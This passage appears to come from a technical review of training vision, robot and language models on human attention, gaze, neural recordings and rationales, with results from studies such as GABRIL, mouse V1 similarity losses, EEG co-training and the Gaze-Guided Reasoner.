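*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that shows when the driver is braking. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and includes ten stops at red traffic lights, each 30 frames long, and the dashboard light shows what the driver did one frame earlier. An agent that brakes whenever the dashboard light is on will be wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it predicts 98% of the driver's actions correctly. But when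 the agent drives on its own, the dashboard light is off at the start. The agent doesn't brake, so the light stays off, and the car runs all ten red lights.

The driver's gaze could prevent this, because drivers look at the traffic light much more than at the dashboard. GABRIL turns each recorded gaze point into a soft-edged spot on the image. It adds weaker spots for the frames just before and after, since people remember what they have just seen and often look at things shortly before they become important. The result is a mask with values from 0 to 1. The loss is

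L = L_BC + λ·L_gaze

where L_BC is the behaviour-cloning loss and L_gaze is the mean squared difference between the mask and the network's own map. This map comes from the strength of the activity at each location in the last convolutional layer, so the penalty needs no second derivatives. The agent uses gaze data only in training.

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator. They also made a "confounded" version of each game, with an on-screen symbol showing the player's previous action. The table gives the average improvement in score over behaviour cloning across the 15 games. GRIL trains the agent to predict gaze as well as actions. GMD randomly switches off some of the network's activity during training, using gaze to guide the selection. OREO randomly switches off whole objects and uses no gaze data.

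| Method | Original games | Confounded games |
|---|---|---|
| GRIL | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GMD + GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| OREO + GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Four other gaze-based methods changed the score by −11.8% to 8.0%. On the original games, GABRIL did no better on average than OREO, which needs no human attention data. Its advantage appeared when the screen showed an obvious symbol to copy. Even then, it only partly offset the harm the symbol caused, and in 11 of the 15 games it still scored lower with the symbol than plain behaviour cloning did without it. In the driving tests, GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones, more than the other methods tested there.

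### Replacing the human maps

An overlapping group of researchers soon found that they did not need the eye tracker. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used the same driving recordings but ignored the gaze data. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, described the task and listed objects that might be relevant. Another model located these objects in each frame. The vision-language model then selected the ones that mattered for the driver's current action, and the method placed soft-edged spots on them.

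The resulting agent had a driving score of 62.4 on familiar routes and 30.2 on new ones, against 47.8 and 12.2 for behaviour cloning. It beat the best gaze-based method by a little over 2.2 and 1.7 points, respectively. These leads are smaller than the standard errors of the agent's scores, 3.9 and 2.8, so the machine-made maps were about as good as gaze but not clearly better. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the maps' source, because AutoFocus-IL penalizes only activity outside the mask, whereas GABRIL fits the whole mask. Without the spots carried over from earlier frames, the agent's score on familiar routes fell to 49.8, close to that of behaviour cloning.

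Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) still relied on people, but at an earlier stage, in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*. Annotators marked the relevant objects in a few frames of robot videos, and software extended the marks to the other frames. The researchers trained a small network on these examples to predict a mask of the relevant objects for a new image and instruction. They then used its masks to guide the attention of much larger robot models during fine-tuning. For one of these models, π0.5, average success on eight simulated tasks rose from 83% to 88% in familiar scenes, and from 41% to 71% when the researchers added irrelevant objects.

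The attention term often conflicted with the main task of predicting actions. In 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, the change that would have improved the model's attention would also have made its predicted actions worse. The researchers removed the conflicting part of the change in these steps. Without this correction, training became unstable.

The two methods keep different parts of the human signal. Sun's masks encode human judgments about what matters in a task. AutoFocus-IL uses the expert's actions but no record of the expert's attention, so its maps depend on what the vision-language model learned about driving from its training data. That should be enough for objects widely known to matter, such as traffic lights and pedestrians. Gaze data could still add information about what a particular expert noticed at a particular moment. For example, AutoFocus-IL reassesses objects only when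 one enters or leaves the scene, so it can miss the moment when a pedestrian already in view steps onto the road. So far, however, there is no evidence in the driving scores that such information improves the agent.

### Same region, different reason

A network's attention map can match people's even when the network relies on different features. Its map may cover a cat's face because it detects the texture of the fur, while people recognize the shape of the head. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) makes the general point that such maps show where a model focuses but not what it perceives there. When he and his colleagues tested the maps with users, they helped expose biases in simple cases but did little to help users understand models in complex ones.

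The human maps have a similar limit. Das and colleagues note that if a region is sufficient to answer a question, so is any larger region that contains it, and that people can often still answer when some of the sufficient region's pixels are missing. A map of sufficient evidence therefore does not show which evidence a person used.

GABRIL's theoretical argument has the same problem. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that an agent will ignore misleading cues if the expert's gaze ignores them and the agent's features contain only the information in the gaze map. But a driver may look at a traffic light in the same way whether it is red or green, so an agent with only this information could not drive. The researchers accept that useful features must contain more than gaze information, but the proof then no longer rules out features that also encode the dashboard light.

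Behavioural tests give better evidence of why a network classifies an image as it does. Fel and colleagues showed people and networks images in which only some of the most important regions were visible, and asked whether each contained an animal. As more of these regions appeared, the harmonized ViT's accuracy rose much as people's did, though its training had not required this. The ordinary ViT's accuracy rose more slowly. However, the experiment varied how much of the evidence was visible, so a network that relied on fur might produce a similar curve.

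A more direct test changes what is inside the region. Chang Ortega and colleagues also used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The network's answer shows which of the two it relies on. For the driving agent, an experimenter could turn the traffic light green while leaving the dashboard light on. An agent that stopped because of the traffic light would then release the brake.

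## Training on recorded brain activity

Recordings of brain activity can carry some of the information that attention maps leave out, because many neurons respond differently depending on what appears in a given place. The most detailed recordings, which follow individual neurons, require surgery, and researchers who train networks on them have mostly used mice and macaques. Recordings from people are usually coarser. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, each of which mixes the activity of a great many cells. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds.

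### Matching similarities or predicting responses

There are two main ways to include such recordings in a loss. Similarity matching penalizes differences between the network's similarity matrix and the neural one. Response prediction adds a second output to the network, called a readout, which estimates each neuron's activity from one of the network's inner layers. The error of this estimate becomes the second term of the loss, and training changes the layers below the readout to reduce that error.

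Li and colleagues argue that similarity matching constrains a network more tightly than predicting neural responses with a linear readout. Suppose two neurons respond to one image with 3 and 1, and to another with 1 and 3. The cosine similarity of the two responses is 0.6. Now suppose a network has two features that match the neurons' responses, except that the first is ten times too large, so the features are 30 and 1 for the first image and 10 and 3 for the second. A linear readout can divide the first feature by ten and predict both neurons perfectly, so the prediction loss is zero. But the network's similarity for the two images is 0.97, because the first feature dominates, and a similarity loss would penalize the difference from 0.6.

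Response prediction, however, is more practical when researchers record a few neurons per session and show different images each time. A readout can be fitted to each neuron using whatever images were shown while it was recorded, whereas computing the neural similarity of two images requires a whole group of neurons' responses to both.

### From mouse recordings to a similarity loss

Li's group used mice because genetic tools let researchers record about 8,000 cells at once in these animals. The mice were awake and could run on a treadmill while they saw 5,100 small grayscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second. A microscope recorded activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The mice saw 100 of the photographs ten times each and the other 5,000 only once.

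The repeated photographs showed how reliable each neuron was. The researchers multiplied each neuron's responses by

w = σ/η

where σ is the standard deviation of its average response across images, and η is the typical size of its variation when the same image appears again. A neuron with σ = 2 and η = 4 gets a weight of 0.5, so it counts for less than one that responds consistently.

This weighting was not enough for the 5,000 photographs that the mice saw only once. The researchers trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response from the image and the mouse's pupil position, pupil size and running speed, so that the model could separate the effect of the image from the effects of movement. They then used its predictions in place of the recorded responses. On the repeated photographs, similarities from single showings had a correlation of 0.39 with similarities averaged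 over the repeats, compared with 0.73 for similarities from the model's predictions.

Next, the researchers subtracted the average response from the predicted responses to each photograph and calculated the cosine for every pair. They averaged the resulting matrices over eight recording scans. With 5,000 photographs, the final matrix covers about 12.5 million pairs. For each pair, the loss is

L_similarity = [arctanh(S_CNN) − arctanh(S_neural)]²

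where S_CNN is the similarity in the network being trained and S_neural is the one derived from the mice. The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1. If the neural similarity is 0 and the network's is 0.1, the loss is 0.010. If the two values are 0.85 and 0.95, the gap is the same but the loss is 0.33, about 33 times as large. A mistake about two images that the mouse brain treats as nearly identical therefore costs much more than the same mistake about two unrelated images.

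It was not clear in advance which layer of the network should resemble V1. The researchers compared five layers, spread evenly through an 18-layer network called ResNet18, and combined their similarities:

S_CNN = Σ_k γ_k S_CNN,k

The weights γ_k are positive and add up to one, and training adjusts them along with the other parameters. Nearly all the weight went to a single layer, usually the fifth but sometimes a neighbouring candidate. The neural data therefore affected the layers after it only indirectly, through the features they received.

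### What the mouse data did for robustness

The networks classified grayscale versions of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. With the strongest random noise added to the test images, the network trained with the mouse data classified about 50% correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network trained without that data. A larger network showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Similarities from a layer of VGG19, an image classifier that earlier work had found to resemble V1, helped less than those from the mice.

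Training on the recorded responses without the predictive model did not produce the same gain. The method therefore depends on that model to denoise the recordings, and the network was trained to match a small artificial network's predictions of mouse V1 responses rather than the responses themselves. Some of what it learned may come from the kinds of patterns that convolutional networks predict easily.

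The group also tested adversarial attacks, which search for a change to an image that is hard for people to notice but makes a network give the wrong answer. One common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in small steps in the direction that raises the network's loss. After each step, it pulls the image back if the total change exceeds a set limit. Measures of the total change include the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

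For each of 1,000 test images, Li and his co-authors looked for the smallest change that would fool the network. Training with neural data raised the median from 0.0025 to 0.0034 in the L∞ norm and from 0.09 to 0.13 in the L2 norm, increases of about 36% and 44%. The changes are still tiny, since on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 0.0034 is less than one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. An earlier network trained on adversarial examples needed a median change of 0.029 in the L∞ norm, more than eight times as much. The researchers point out that adversarial training tends to protect against the type of change used in training and can leave networks weaker against others, whereas the neural data were not chosen with any attack in mind.

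### Predicting monkey neurons as a second task

In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) used response prediction. They recorded 458 V1 neurons from two macaques over 32 sessions. The monkeys fixed their gaze on a spot while about 24,000 grayscale photographs appeared for 120 milliseconds each. As in the mouse study, the researchers trained a model to predict the neurons' responses, then used it to generate responses to all 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. They trained a version of the VGG-19 network to classify these images and to use a layer in its lower half to predict the generated responses.

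The researchers did not choose a fixed weight λ for the neural data. They used

L = L_class/σ_c² + L_neural/(2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n

and let training adjust σ_c and σ_n as well. For a given neural loss, the total is lowest when σ_n² equals that loss. The weight on the neural loss, 1/(2σ_n²), is then 1 for a loss of 0.5 and 10 for a loss of 0.05. A task thus gains weight as its loss shrinks, which keeps the two tasks in balance. The logarithms stop training from making both σ values ever larger, which would otherwise be an easy way to reduce the total.

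Before using the monkey recordings, the group tested whether a network could become more robust by learning to predict a robust system's responses to clean images. They trained one network on distorted images and recorded how its lower layers responded to clean ones. They then trained a second network to classify clean images and predict those responses. The second network became nearly as robust as the first in most cases, although it was never trained on distorted images. This means that a robust system's responses to clean images reflect some of its robustness.

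The researchers tested the network trained with generated monkey responses on 14 kinds of image distortion, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity. For each kind, they divided its accuracy by that of a network trained only to classify. The ratios averaged 118%. The network did better than the classification-only network on nine of the 14 distortions, mostly those involving noise, blur and digital artefacts, but showed no overall gain on weather effects. Accuracy on clean images fell from 49.3% to 46.3%. The researchers did not test adversarial attacks.

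Training directly on the recorded responses gave a score of 109%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing noise, because the generated responses also covered about four times as many images, and these were the same images the network was learning to classify. Shuffling the generated responses among the images gave a score of 98%.

Safarani and her co-authors also examined what had changed inside the network. They reconstructed images from the activity of the layer that predicted the neurons' responses, limiting the total contrast in each image so that it would be concentrated in the features that affected the layer most. On 70 photographs, reconstructions from the network trained on monkey data tended to have more of their contrast in regions that attract the eye, such as the outlines of central objects, than those from the ordinary network. The researchers stress that this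 is a correlation, so it does not establish that sensitivity to outlines made the network more robust.

### Later stages of the visual system

V1 neurons respond mainly to simple features such as edges and bars, so their activity gives a network little information about what cows have in common. The inferior temporal (IT) cortex is near the end of the pathway that primates use to recognize objects, and its responses depend much more on what the object is.

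Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, used IT recordings from six macaques to fine-tune a network that could already classify ImageNet photographs. They trained one of its late stages to resemble IT while preserving the network's ability to recognize objects. Their loss used centered kernel alignment, a score that compares two similarity matrices as wholes. They measured the resemblance on animals and images not used in training. Networks that resembled IT more closely also made choices more like those of people and were harder to fool with adversarial attacks. These improvements carried over to images with different visual statistics, but not to kinds of objects missing from the IT training data. This may limit how well neural data can correct shortcuts nobody has thought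 of. The recordings seem to help with the categories they cover, much as AligNet helped most with the categories common in THINGS.

In a more recent study, *Monkey upload*, Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) found less. They aligned three stages of one network with macaque recordings from V1, IT and V4, which lies between the other two. The V1 data came from 166 neurons, and the other two sets from 88 and 168 recording sites. The network was CORnet-Z, a shallow model whose layers correspond to these areas, and they trained it from scratch on CIFAR-100. They compared three alignment losses, each of which maps network and brain activity into a shared space and brings the two responses to the same image closer together.

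They tested 19 kinds of distortion over ten training runs, paired each run with a baseline run that had the same starting parameters, and corrected for multiple comparisons. With all three areas, the most successful loss, VICReg, significantly improved accuracy on four distortions: contrast, saturation, fog and frost. Deep canonical correlation analysis didn't significantly improve accuracy on any, although earlier work had reported good results with it. InfoNCE improved accuracy on one distortion according to the detailed results and two according to the abstract.

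Fog and frost are weather effects, the group in which Safarani's network showed no gain. The two studies used different networks, recordings and losses, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do mean that nobody can yet predict from the brain area which distortions a network will handle better. Jain and colleagues suggest that Dapello's group may have had more success because it started from a deeper network with much richer features. They add that its monkeys saw single objects from only ten categories, which may have produced more consistent responses and so also helped.

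*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tests whether nine networks made robust by training on adversarial examples are more like macaque V4 and IT than ordinary networks are. It compares the evidence that two systems provide for a classification on each image. The robust networks were no more similar to the monkeys, though they had become much less similar to the ordinary networks. This does not refute Dapello's finding, since a network could gain robustness by becoming more like IT even if other networks gain it in a different way.

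This work rests on the hope that brains resist attacks that defeat networks. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) examined how sensitive macaque IT neurons are to small, deliberately chosen changes in an image. As its title indicates, however, these neurons may be no more resistant than the units of a network trained on adversarial examples. If so, copying IT could help an undefended network but would not necessarily improve on adversarial training. Some of people's resistance might come from how the brain combines many neurons, which matching individual responses may not capture.

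### Co-training with human EEG

Scalp electrodes are cheaper than implants and can be used with people, who can view many more kinds of images. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (Guo, Choksi and colleagues, 2024) used EEG from ten people who had viewed 16,540 photographs from THINGS, in 1,654 categories. The researchers averaged the recordings from four viewings of each photograph and kept 17 electrodes over the back of the head. With 100 time points over one second, this gave 1,700 numbers per photograph.

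They started from ResNet50, a network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it to both classify the photographs and predict the EEG. The loss balanced the two tasks automatically, much as Safarani's did. To see whether the result depended on the design, they built 24 versions that differed in how they predicted the EEG and which parts of the network they used to do it. They trained each version separately on each person's data with three random starting points, for a total of 720 networks.

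The table gives the average gain in accuracy under attack, compared with a ResNet50 trained only to classify. The averages cover the stronger settings of each attack, all ten people and all three starting points. The Carlini & Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error.

| Attack | Least successful design | Most successful design |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 | 1.9 points | 8.0 points |
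| PGD, L∞ | 1.1 points | 4.4 points |
| Carlini & Wagner, L2 | 1.3 points | 7.6 points |

Every design became more robust, on average, under every attack. The most successful design predicted the EEG from the last two of the network's four blocks. Shuffled and random EEG also improved robustness, though less than real recordings did in the design for which the researchers showed the comparison.

Networks that predicted the EEG better tended to gain more robustness, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61 for the three attacks. These figures are for activity between 90 and 140 milliseconds after the image appeared. Guo and colleagues chose that window because it gave the highest correlation, which tends to exaggerate the figure. The networks also differed in design, and a design that gives the EEG branch better features could improve both EEG prediction and robustness without one causing the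 other. Safarani's group had found a similar relationship in a cleaner comparison, among networks that shared one design and differed mainly in how much neural data they received.

The networks best predicted the electrodes over the earliest visual areas, at the very back of the head, but electrodes slightly further forward were more closely linked to robustness. The researchers take this as a sign that later stages of visual processing contribute more to robustness, in line with the interest in IT. However, EEG cannot locate activity precisely, so the recordings do not identify the areas responsible.

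### Speech models tuned on fMRI

Outside vision, researchers have mainly hoped that brain data will help models represent meaning. Speech models' resemblance to the brain's language areas depends heavily on simple properties of the sound. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2025), Moussa, Klakow and Toneva introduced brain-tuning, fine-tuning models from three pretrained families to predict fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Response prediction is the training objective itself here, rather than an addition to a classification loss. After brain-tuning, the models predicted new recordings from language areas better, relied less on simple sound features to do so, and improved on a range of other language tasks.

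The original method depended on the data available from each participant. Moussa and Toneva addressed this in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) by training one model to predict the responses of several people together. The new model needed about a fifth as much fMRI data to predict a new person's responses, and its agreement with brain activity rose by up to 50%. It also did better on tasks that depend on meaning. The model still needs some recordings from each new person because brains differ in layout, but the smaller data requirement suggests that it learned something people share rather than the peculiarities of a few listeners. These tests did not measure whether brain-tuned models resist attacks or avoid shortcuts.

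### What noisy recordings and small samples allow

Every study of this kind has to divide a limited recording time between repeating images and showing new ones. Suppose a neuron's true response varies across images with a variance of 1, and random noise adds a variance of 4. The expected correlation between two single recordings of the same images is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Averaging ten repeats divides the noise variance by ten, which raises the correlation between two such averages to 1/(1 + 0.4), or 0.71. But in the same recording time the animal sees only a tenth as many images. A predictive model can avoid the need for repeats because it can learn a neuron's preferences from thousands of different images, each shown once. However, a network trained on the model's predictions can't learn any unusual feature of the brain that the model misses.

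The number of animals is a separate limit. Safarani's group had data from 458 neurons but only two monkeys. The error bars in the mouse and V1 monkey studies come from repeated training runs with different random starting points, so they show how much the result depends on chance in training, not whether recordings from other animals would produce the same gain. Dapello's tests on animals left out of the training and Guo's separate networks for ten people give better evidence on this point.

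Image size and variety also limit what these results can establish. The mouse study and Jain's experiments used 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR images, and Safarani's used grayscale images 64 pixels wide. Networks for such images are small and start out fragile, so they have plenty of room to improve. Guo's group and Dapello's started with networks trained on full ImageNet photographs, which makes their gains more relevant to ordinary vision systems. However, Guo's test set had only one photograph for each of its 1,654 categories, and the network had learned those same categories with the EEG.

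## Training language models on human rationales and eye movements

Brain recordings require expensive equipment and a lot of statistical cleaning. With text, researchers can instead ask people why they chose an answer. People give this reason, called a rationale, by either marking the words that support the answer or writing an explanation.

One widely used dataset, e-SNLI, contains both forms for about 550,000 pairs of sentences. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) gives an example in which the first sentence describes a wet brown dog swimming towards the camera and the second describes a dog sleeping in his bed. The label is "contradiction", and the written explanation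 is that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. Stacey and colleagues converted such explanations into marked words by marking each word in the two sentences that also appears in the explanation, except very common words. In this example, the marked words are "dog", "swims" and "sleeping".

Models often learn to guess the label from the second sentence alone. For example, if most second sentences about sleeping were labeled "contradiction", a model could ignore the swimming dog. The marked words show that people used both sentences.

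### Penalizing reliance on the wrong words

As with the other human signals, training on marked words adds a weighted term, here L_rationale, to the task loss. This term needs a measure of how much the model relies on each word. Many studies use attention weights. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer updates the representation of a word by mixing in information from the others, and the attention weights set the proportions. Text classifiers such as BERT usually take their answer from a special marker at the start of the text, so researchers look at how much attention this marker pays to each word in the last layer. For one set of weights, Stacey's group used

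L_rationale = Σ_i (a_i − d_i)²

where a_i is the attention to word i. The target d_i is zero for unmarked words and divides a total of one equally among the marked words.

Suppose a model classifies film reviews, and most of the training reviews that mention Netflix are negative. Given the phrase "A charming Netflix film", the model assigns the four words attention weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. A person has marked only "charming", so the targets are 0, 1, 0 and 0. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the weights and the targets, 0.01 + 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 1.02. If training changes the weights to 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.12.

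The alternative is to use gradients, as in the importance maps for images. A common version multiplies each input value by the derivative of the model's score with respect to that value. For example, a simple classifier might add +1 for "charming", −2 for "Netflix" and nothing for the other two words. Its score is −1, so it wrongly classifies the review as negative. If each word present has an input value of 1, the attributions of "charming" and "Netflix" are +1 and −2. A penalty on the squared attributions of unmarked words is then 4, and training can reduce it only by moving the weight of "Netflix" toward zero. Once this weight is above −1, the score is positive and the classification is correct.

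In this classifier, a word's attribution is exactly its contribution to the answer. Attention weights are not guaranteed to measure this contribution, because earlier layers may already have mixed information about "Netflix" into the representation of "charming". The last layer can then attend only to the marked word, "charming", and still use the misleading word, "Netflix".

### Accuracy in and out of domain

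In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) report that earlier attempts to train on rationales had generally failed to make models significantly more accurate. Stacey's group obtained small but reliable gains. Over 25 training runs, attention supervision raised BERT's average accuracy on new e-SNLI pairs from 89.8% to 90.2%. On the pairs that a model could not solve from the second sentence alone, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 80.2%. Accuracy also rose by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points on MNLI, which has more varied kinds of text, and by 1.6 points on HANS, where common grammatical shortcuts give wrong answers. It did not improve on ANLI, a deliberately difficult set of examples.

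The researchers also shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence. Accuracy on new pairs then fell to 89.5%, below BERT's accuracy without attention supervision. The gain therefore depended on which words people had marked, unlike some of the gains from brain data, which partly remained after shuffling. A stronger model, DeBERTa, improved by only 0.1 points with the unshuffled targets.

Larger gains appear when the test texts come from another source. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared 18 versions of the rationale loss on the BigBird model. The model was trained to classify short excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, then tested on other reviews. No version significantly improved accuracy on new excerpts from the training collection. But one attention-based version raised accuracy from 92.1% to 94.8% on restaurant reviews and from 89.8% to 96.2% on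 long film reviews. Versions that used a separately trained network to identify important words were unreliable, and the worst scored 74.7% on the long film reviews.

These averages come from only three training runs, and the ordinary model's accuracy on long film reviews varied widely between them. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, ran a very similar experiment 15 times. Their gain on the long film reviews was about two points on a related score, from 91.0 to 93.1, and much of it came from fewer runs going badly.

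Joshi and colleagues also replaced the words marked in each review with general lists of positive and negative words. With a gradient-based loss, the lists worked about as well as the markings did on reviews from other sources. Most of the useful information for sentiment may therefore be that words like "charming" matter, which people can specify without reading each review. The lists did worse on artificial tests of particular skills, such as handling negation, where a word's meaning depends on its context.

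*ER-TEST* covers few tasks, and its gains do not seem to carry over to every task. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) trained four small language models on 14 versions of six tasks, including hate speech detection and grammar. Attention supervision raised the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version, but only ten of these improved consistently across repeated runs. BERT improved by 14% at recognizing arguments on unfamiliar topics, but two models that read only from left to right did not benefit on this task.

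### Rationales that mislead

Human rationales vary in quality, which is part of the trouble. Carton and colleagues found that an ordinary BERT model answered 68% of reading comprehension questions correctly from the full text, and 74% when it saw only the sentences that people had marked. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed about 40% of the marked words, but adding an equal number of irrelevant words did much less harm, so marking too little seems worse than marking too much. Similarly, Kamp's group found that, for hate speech, training generally worked better with every word that any annotator had marked than with only the words that all of them had marked.

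BERT answered about a quarter of the questions wrongly when given only the marked sentences. It would have answered 27% of these correctly from the full text, so in those cases omitting the rest of the text caused the error. Carton's group changed the training in response, for example by ignoring unhelpful rationales. Accuracy rose by 3% on the reading comprehension questions but by only 0.4% on e-SNLI.

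A rationale can also give away the answer. The annotators of e-SNLI received different instructions for different labels, so the pattern of marked words partly reveals the label. Carton and colleagues trained a model on these marked words, and it was nearly 100% accurate when given them, but that is weak evidence of how well it would do on unmarked sentences.

### Whether the model uses the marked words

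Even when accuracy improves, the model may not be relying on the words that people marked. Ferreira's group checked this by measuring reliance in several ways while training on only one of them. They scored each measure by how well it ranked marked words above unmarked ones, with 100 for a perfect ranking. Supervising attention in the last layer raised that attention's score from 35.6 to 78.6. A measure that traces influence through the whole network barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4, and another rose slightly, from 59.0 to 64.5. The model had mostly learned to direct its last-layer attention to the marked words while computing its answer much as before.

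The researchers then forced the model to keep the rationale loss low. When they supervised a measure that combines attention from all layers, the other measures also rose, so the model apparently relied more on the marked words. But its score fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on new excerpts from the training collection, from 91.0 to 89.6 on long film reviews, and from 94.4 to 92.4 on restaurant reviews. This undermines the usual explanation for the gains, that models generalize better because they use the words people use. The supervision may instead steer training away from poor solutions in some other way.

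### What eye movements measure

Marking words takes deliberate effort, and people may leave out words they used without noticing. Eye trackers record what people do as they read. A reader's eyes stop on one place, usually for a fraction of a second, and then jump to the next. Each stop is a fixation, and researchers summarize the fixations on a word in several ways. Suppose a reader looks at a word for 200 milliseconds, goes back to an earlier word for 150, returns for 250, and then moves on. The first fixation duration is 200 milliseconds, and the total reading time is 450. The go-past time, which includes the time spent on the earlier word, is 600.

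A long reading time suggests that a word took effort, but the reason may be that the word was important, or merely that it was rare or confusing. The survey *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026) notes that readers differ a great deal. People also take in more than the word they are looking at. In English, useful vision extends about 3 or 4 letters to the left of a fixation and 14 or 15 to the right.

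Researchers can use gaze data in training in several ways. They can have a model predict reading times as an auxiliary task, much as one of the Atari agents described earlier predicted where players looked. They can also train a model's attention to match reading times instead of marked words. Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kozlova and her co-authors that tried this on the task of working out what a pronoun refers to, and it mostly didn't improve performance. A third approach adds gaze data to a reward model, which learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train a language model.

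There is too little recorded gaze to cover the large datasets of preferences, according to the review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025). GazeReward, a method introduced in *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024), therefore uses another model to predict how long people would look at each word. It adds these predictions to the text that the reward model receives. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, refined the method by spreading each predicted reading time over neighbouring words. A word at distance n from the fixated one receives a share proportional to

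exp(−n²/2σ²)

with separate values of σ for the left and right, which training adjusts. In the setting with the highest accuracy, the averages were 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. The next word to the right then receives 96% as much as the fixated word, and the next one to the left only 46%. This resembles human vision, but σ varied considerably between runs, and in one of the four settings the two sides hardly differed.

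On a set of conversations, the refined method predicted 74.8% of human preferences correctly in that setting, compared with 69.2% for the original GazeReward. In the two settings that combined gaze and text by simple addition, the gains were only 1.6 and 1.9 points. Both methods use gaze, so these comparisons do not show how much gaze contributes. The predicted reading times also depend only on the text, so they can reflect what the model that produces them has learned about reading in general, but not how the people who gave the preferences read the responses.

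### The Gaze-Guided Reasoner

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) used real eye-movement recordings, though of people looking at images rather than reading text. The researchers tracked the eyes of 58 people over 7,109 trials: 2,652 counting tasks, 2,312 questions about charts and 2,145 searches for something in a picture. They used 6,411 trials for training and the other 698 for evaluation.

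The goal was to train a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write out its reasoning and give image coordinates for the evidence at each step. A much larger model produced the training texts. It received the image, the question and usually a list of the person's fixations, but not the correct answer. For each trial, the researchers generated 25 texts and discarded those with wrong answers, contradictions or excessive repetition. They compared six conditions:

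- **Gaze-All:** The larger model had to write a reasoning step for every fixation.
- **Gaze-Subset:** It could choose among the fixations but not add other locations.
- **Gaze-Guided Reasoner (GGR):** It could use the fixations as hints, ignore any of them and add other locations.
- **Raw-Gaze:** The training text consisted of the fixation coordinates, interleaved with what the person had said aloud while solving the task.
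- **Shuffled:** This was the same as Gaze-All, but with fixations from a different example.
- **No-Gaze:** The larger model received no fixations.

After fine-tuning on these texts, most versions went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and valid formatting but used no gaze data. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, along with gaze alignment in bits per fixation.

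| Condition | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Alignment after fine-tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Alignment after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.5% | 0.46 | – | – |
| No-Gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Raw-Gaze | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| Gaze-All | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Gaze-Subset | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
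| GGR | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

To calculate gaze alignment, the researchers blurred the model's coordinates into a map and measured the map's value where people had looked. A score of 0 bits means the map did no better than a uniform one, and each additional bit means a doubling of the value relative to the uniform level. GGR's final score of 1.15 corresponds to about 2.2 times the uniform level, and No-Gaze's score of 0.99 to about 2.0 times. When the researchers used half of the human fixations to predict the other half, the score was 1.97, or about 3.9 times the uniform level. The score doesn't account for the order or duration of fixations.

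Copying human gaze more completely made the model less accurate. Gaze-All was the most aligned version after fine-tuning but hardly more accurate than the original model. It often re-examined the same places and got stuck in loops. Sarch and colleagues point out that people look back at things partly because their memory is limited in ways the model's is not. GGR also outperformed Gaze-Subset, but this comparison is less clean because the larger model wrote the Gaze-All and Gaze-Subset texts in three stages and the GGR texts in one. These three conditions ranked in the same order with two other base models.

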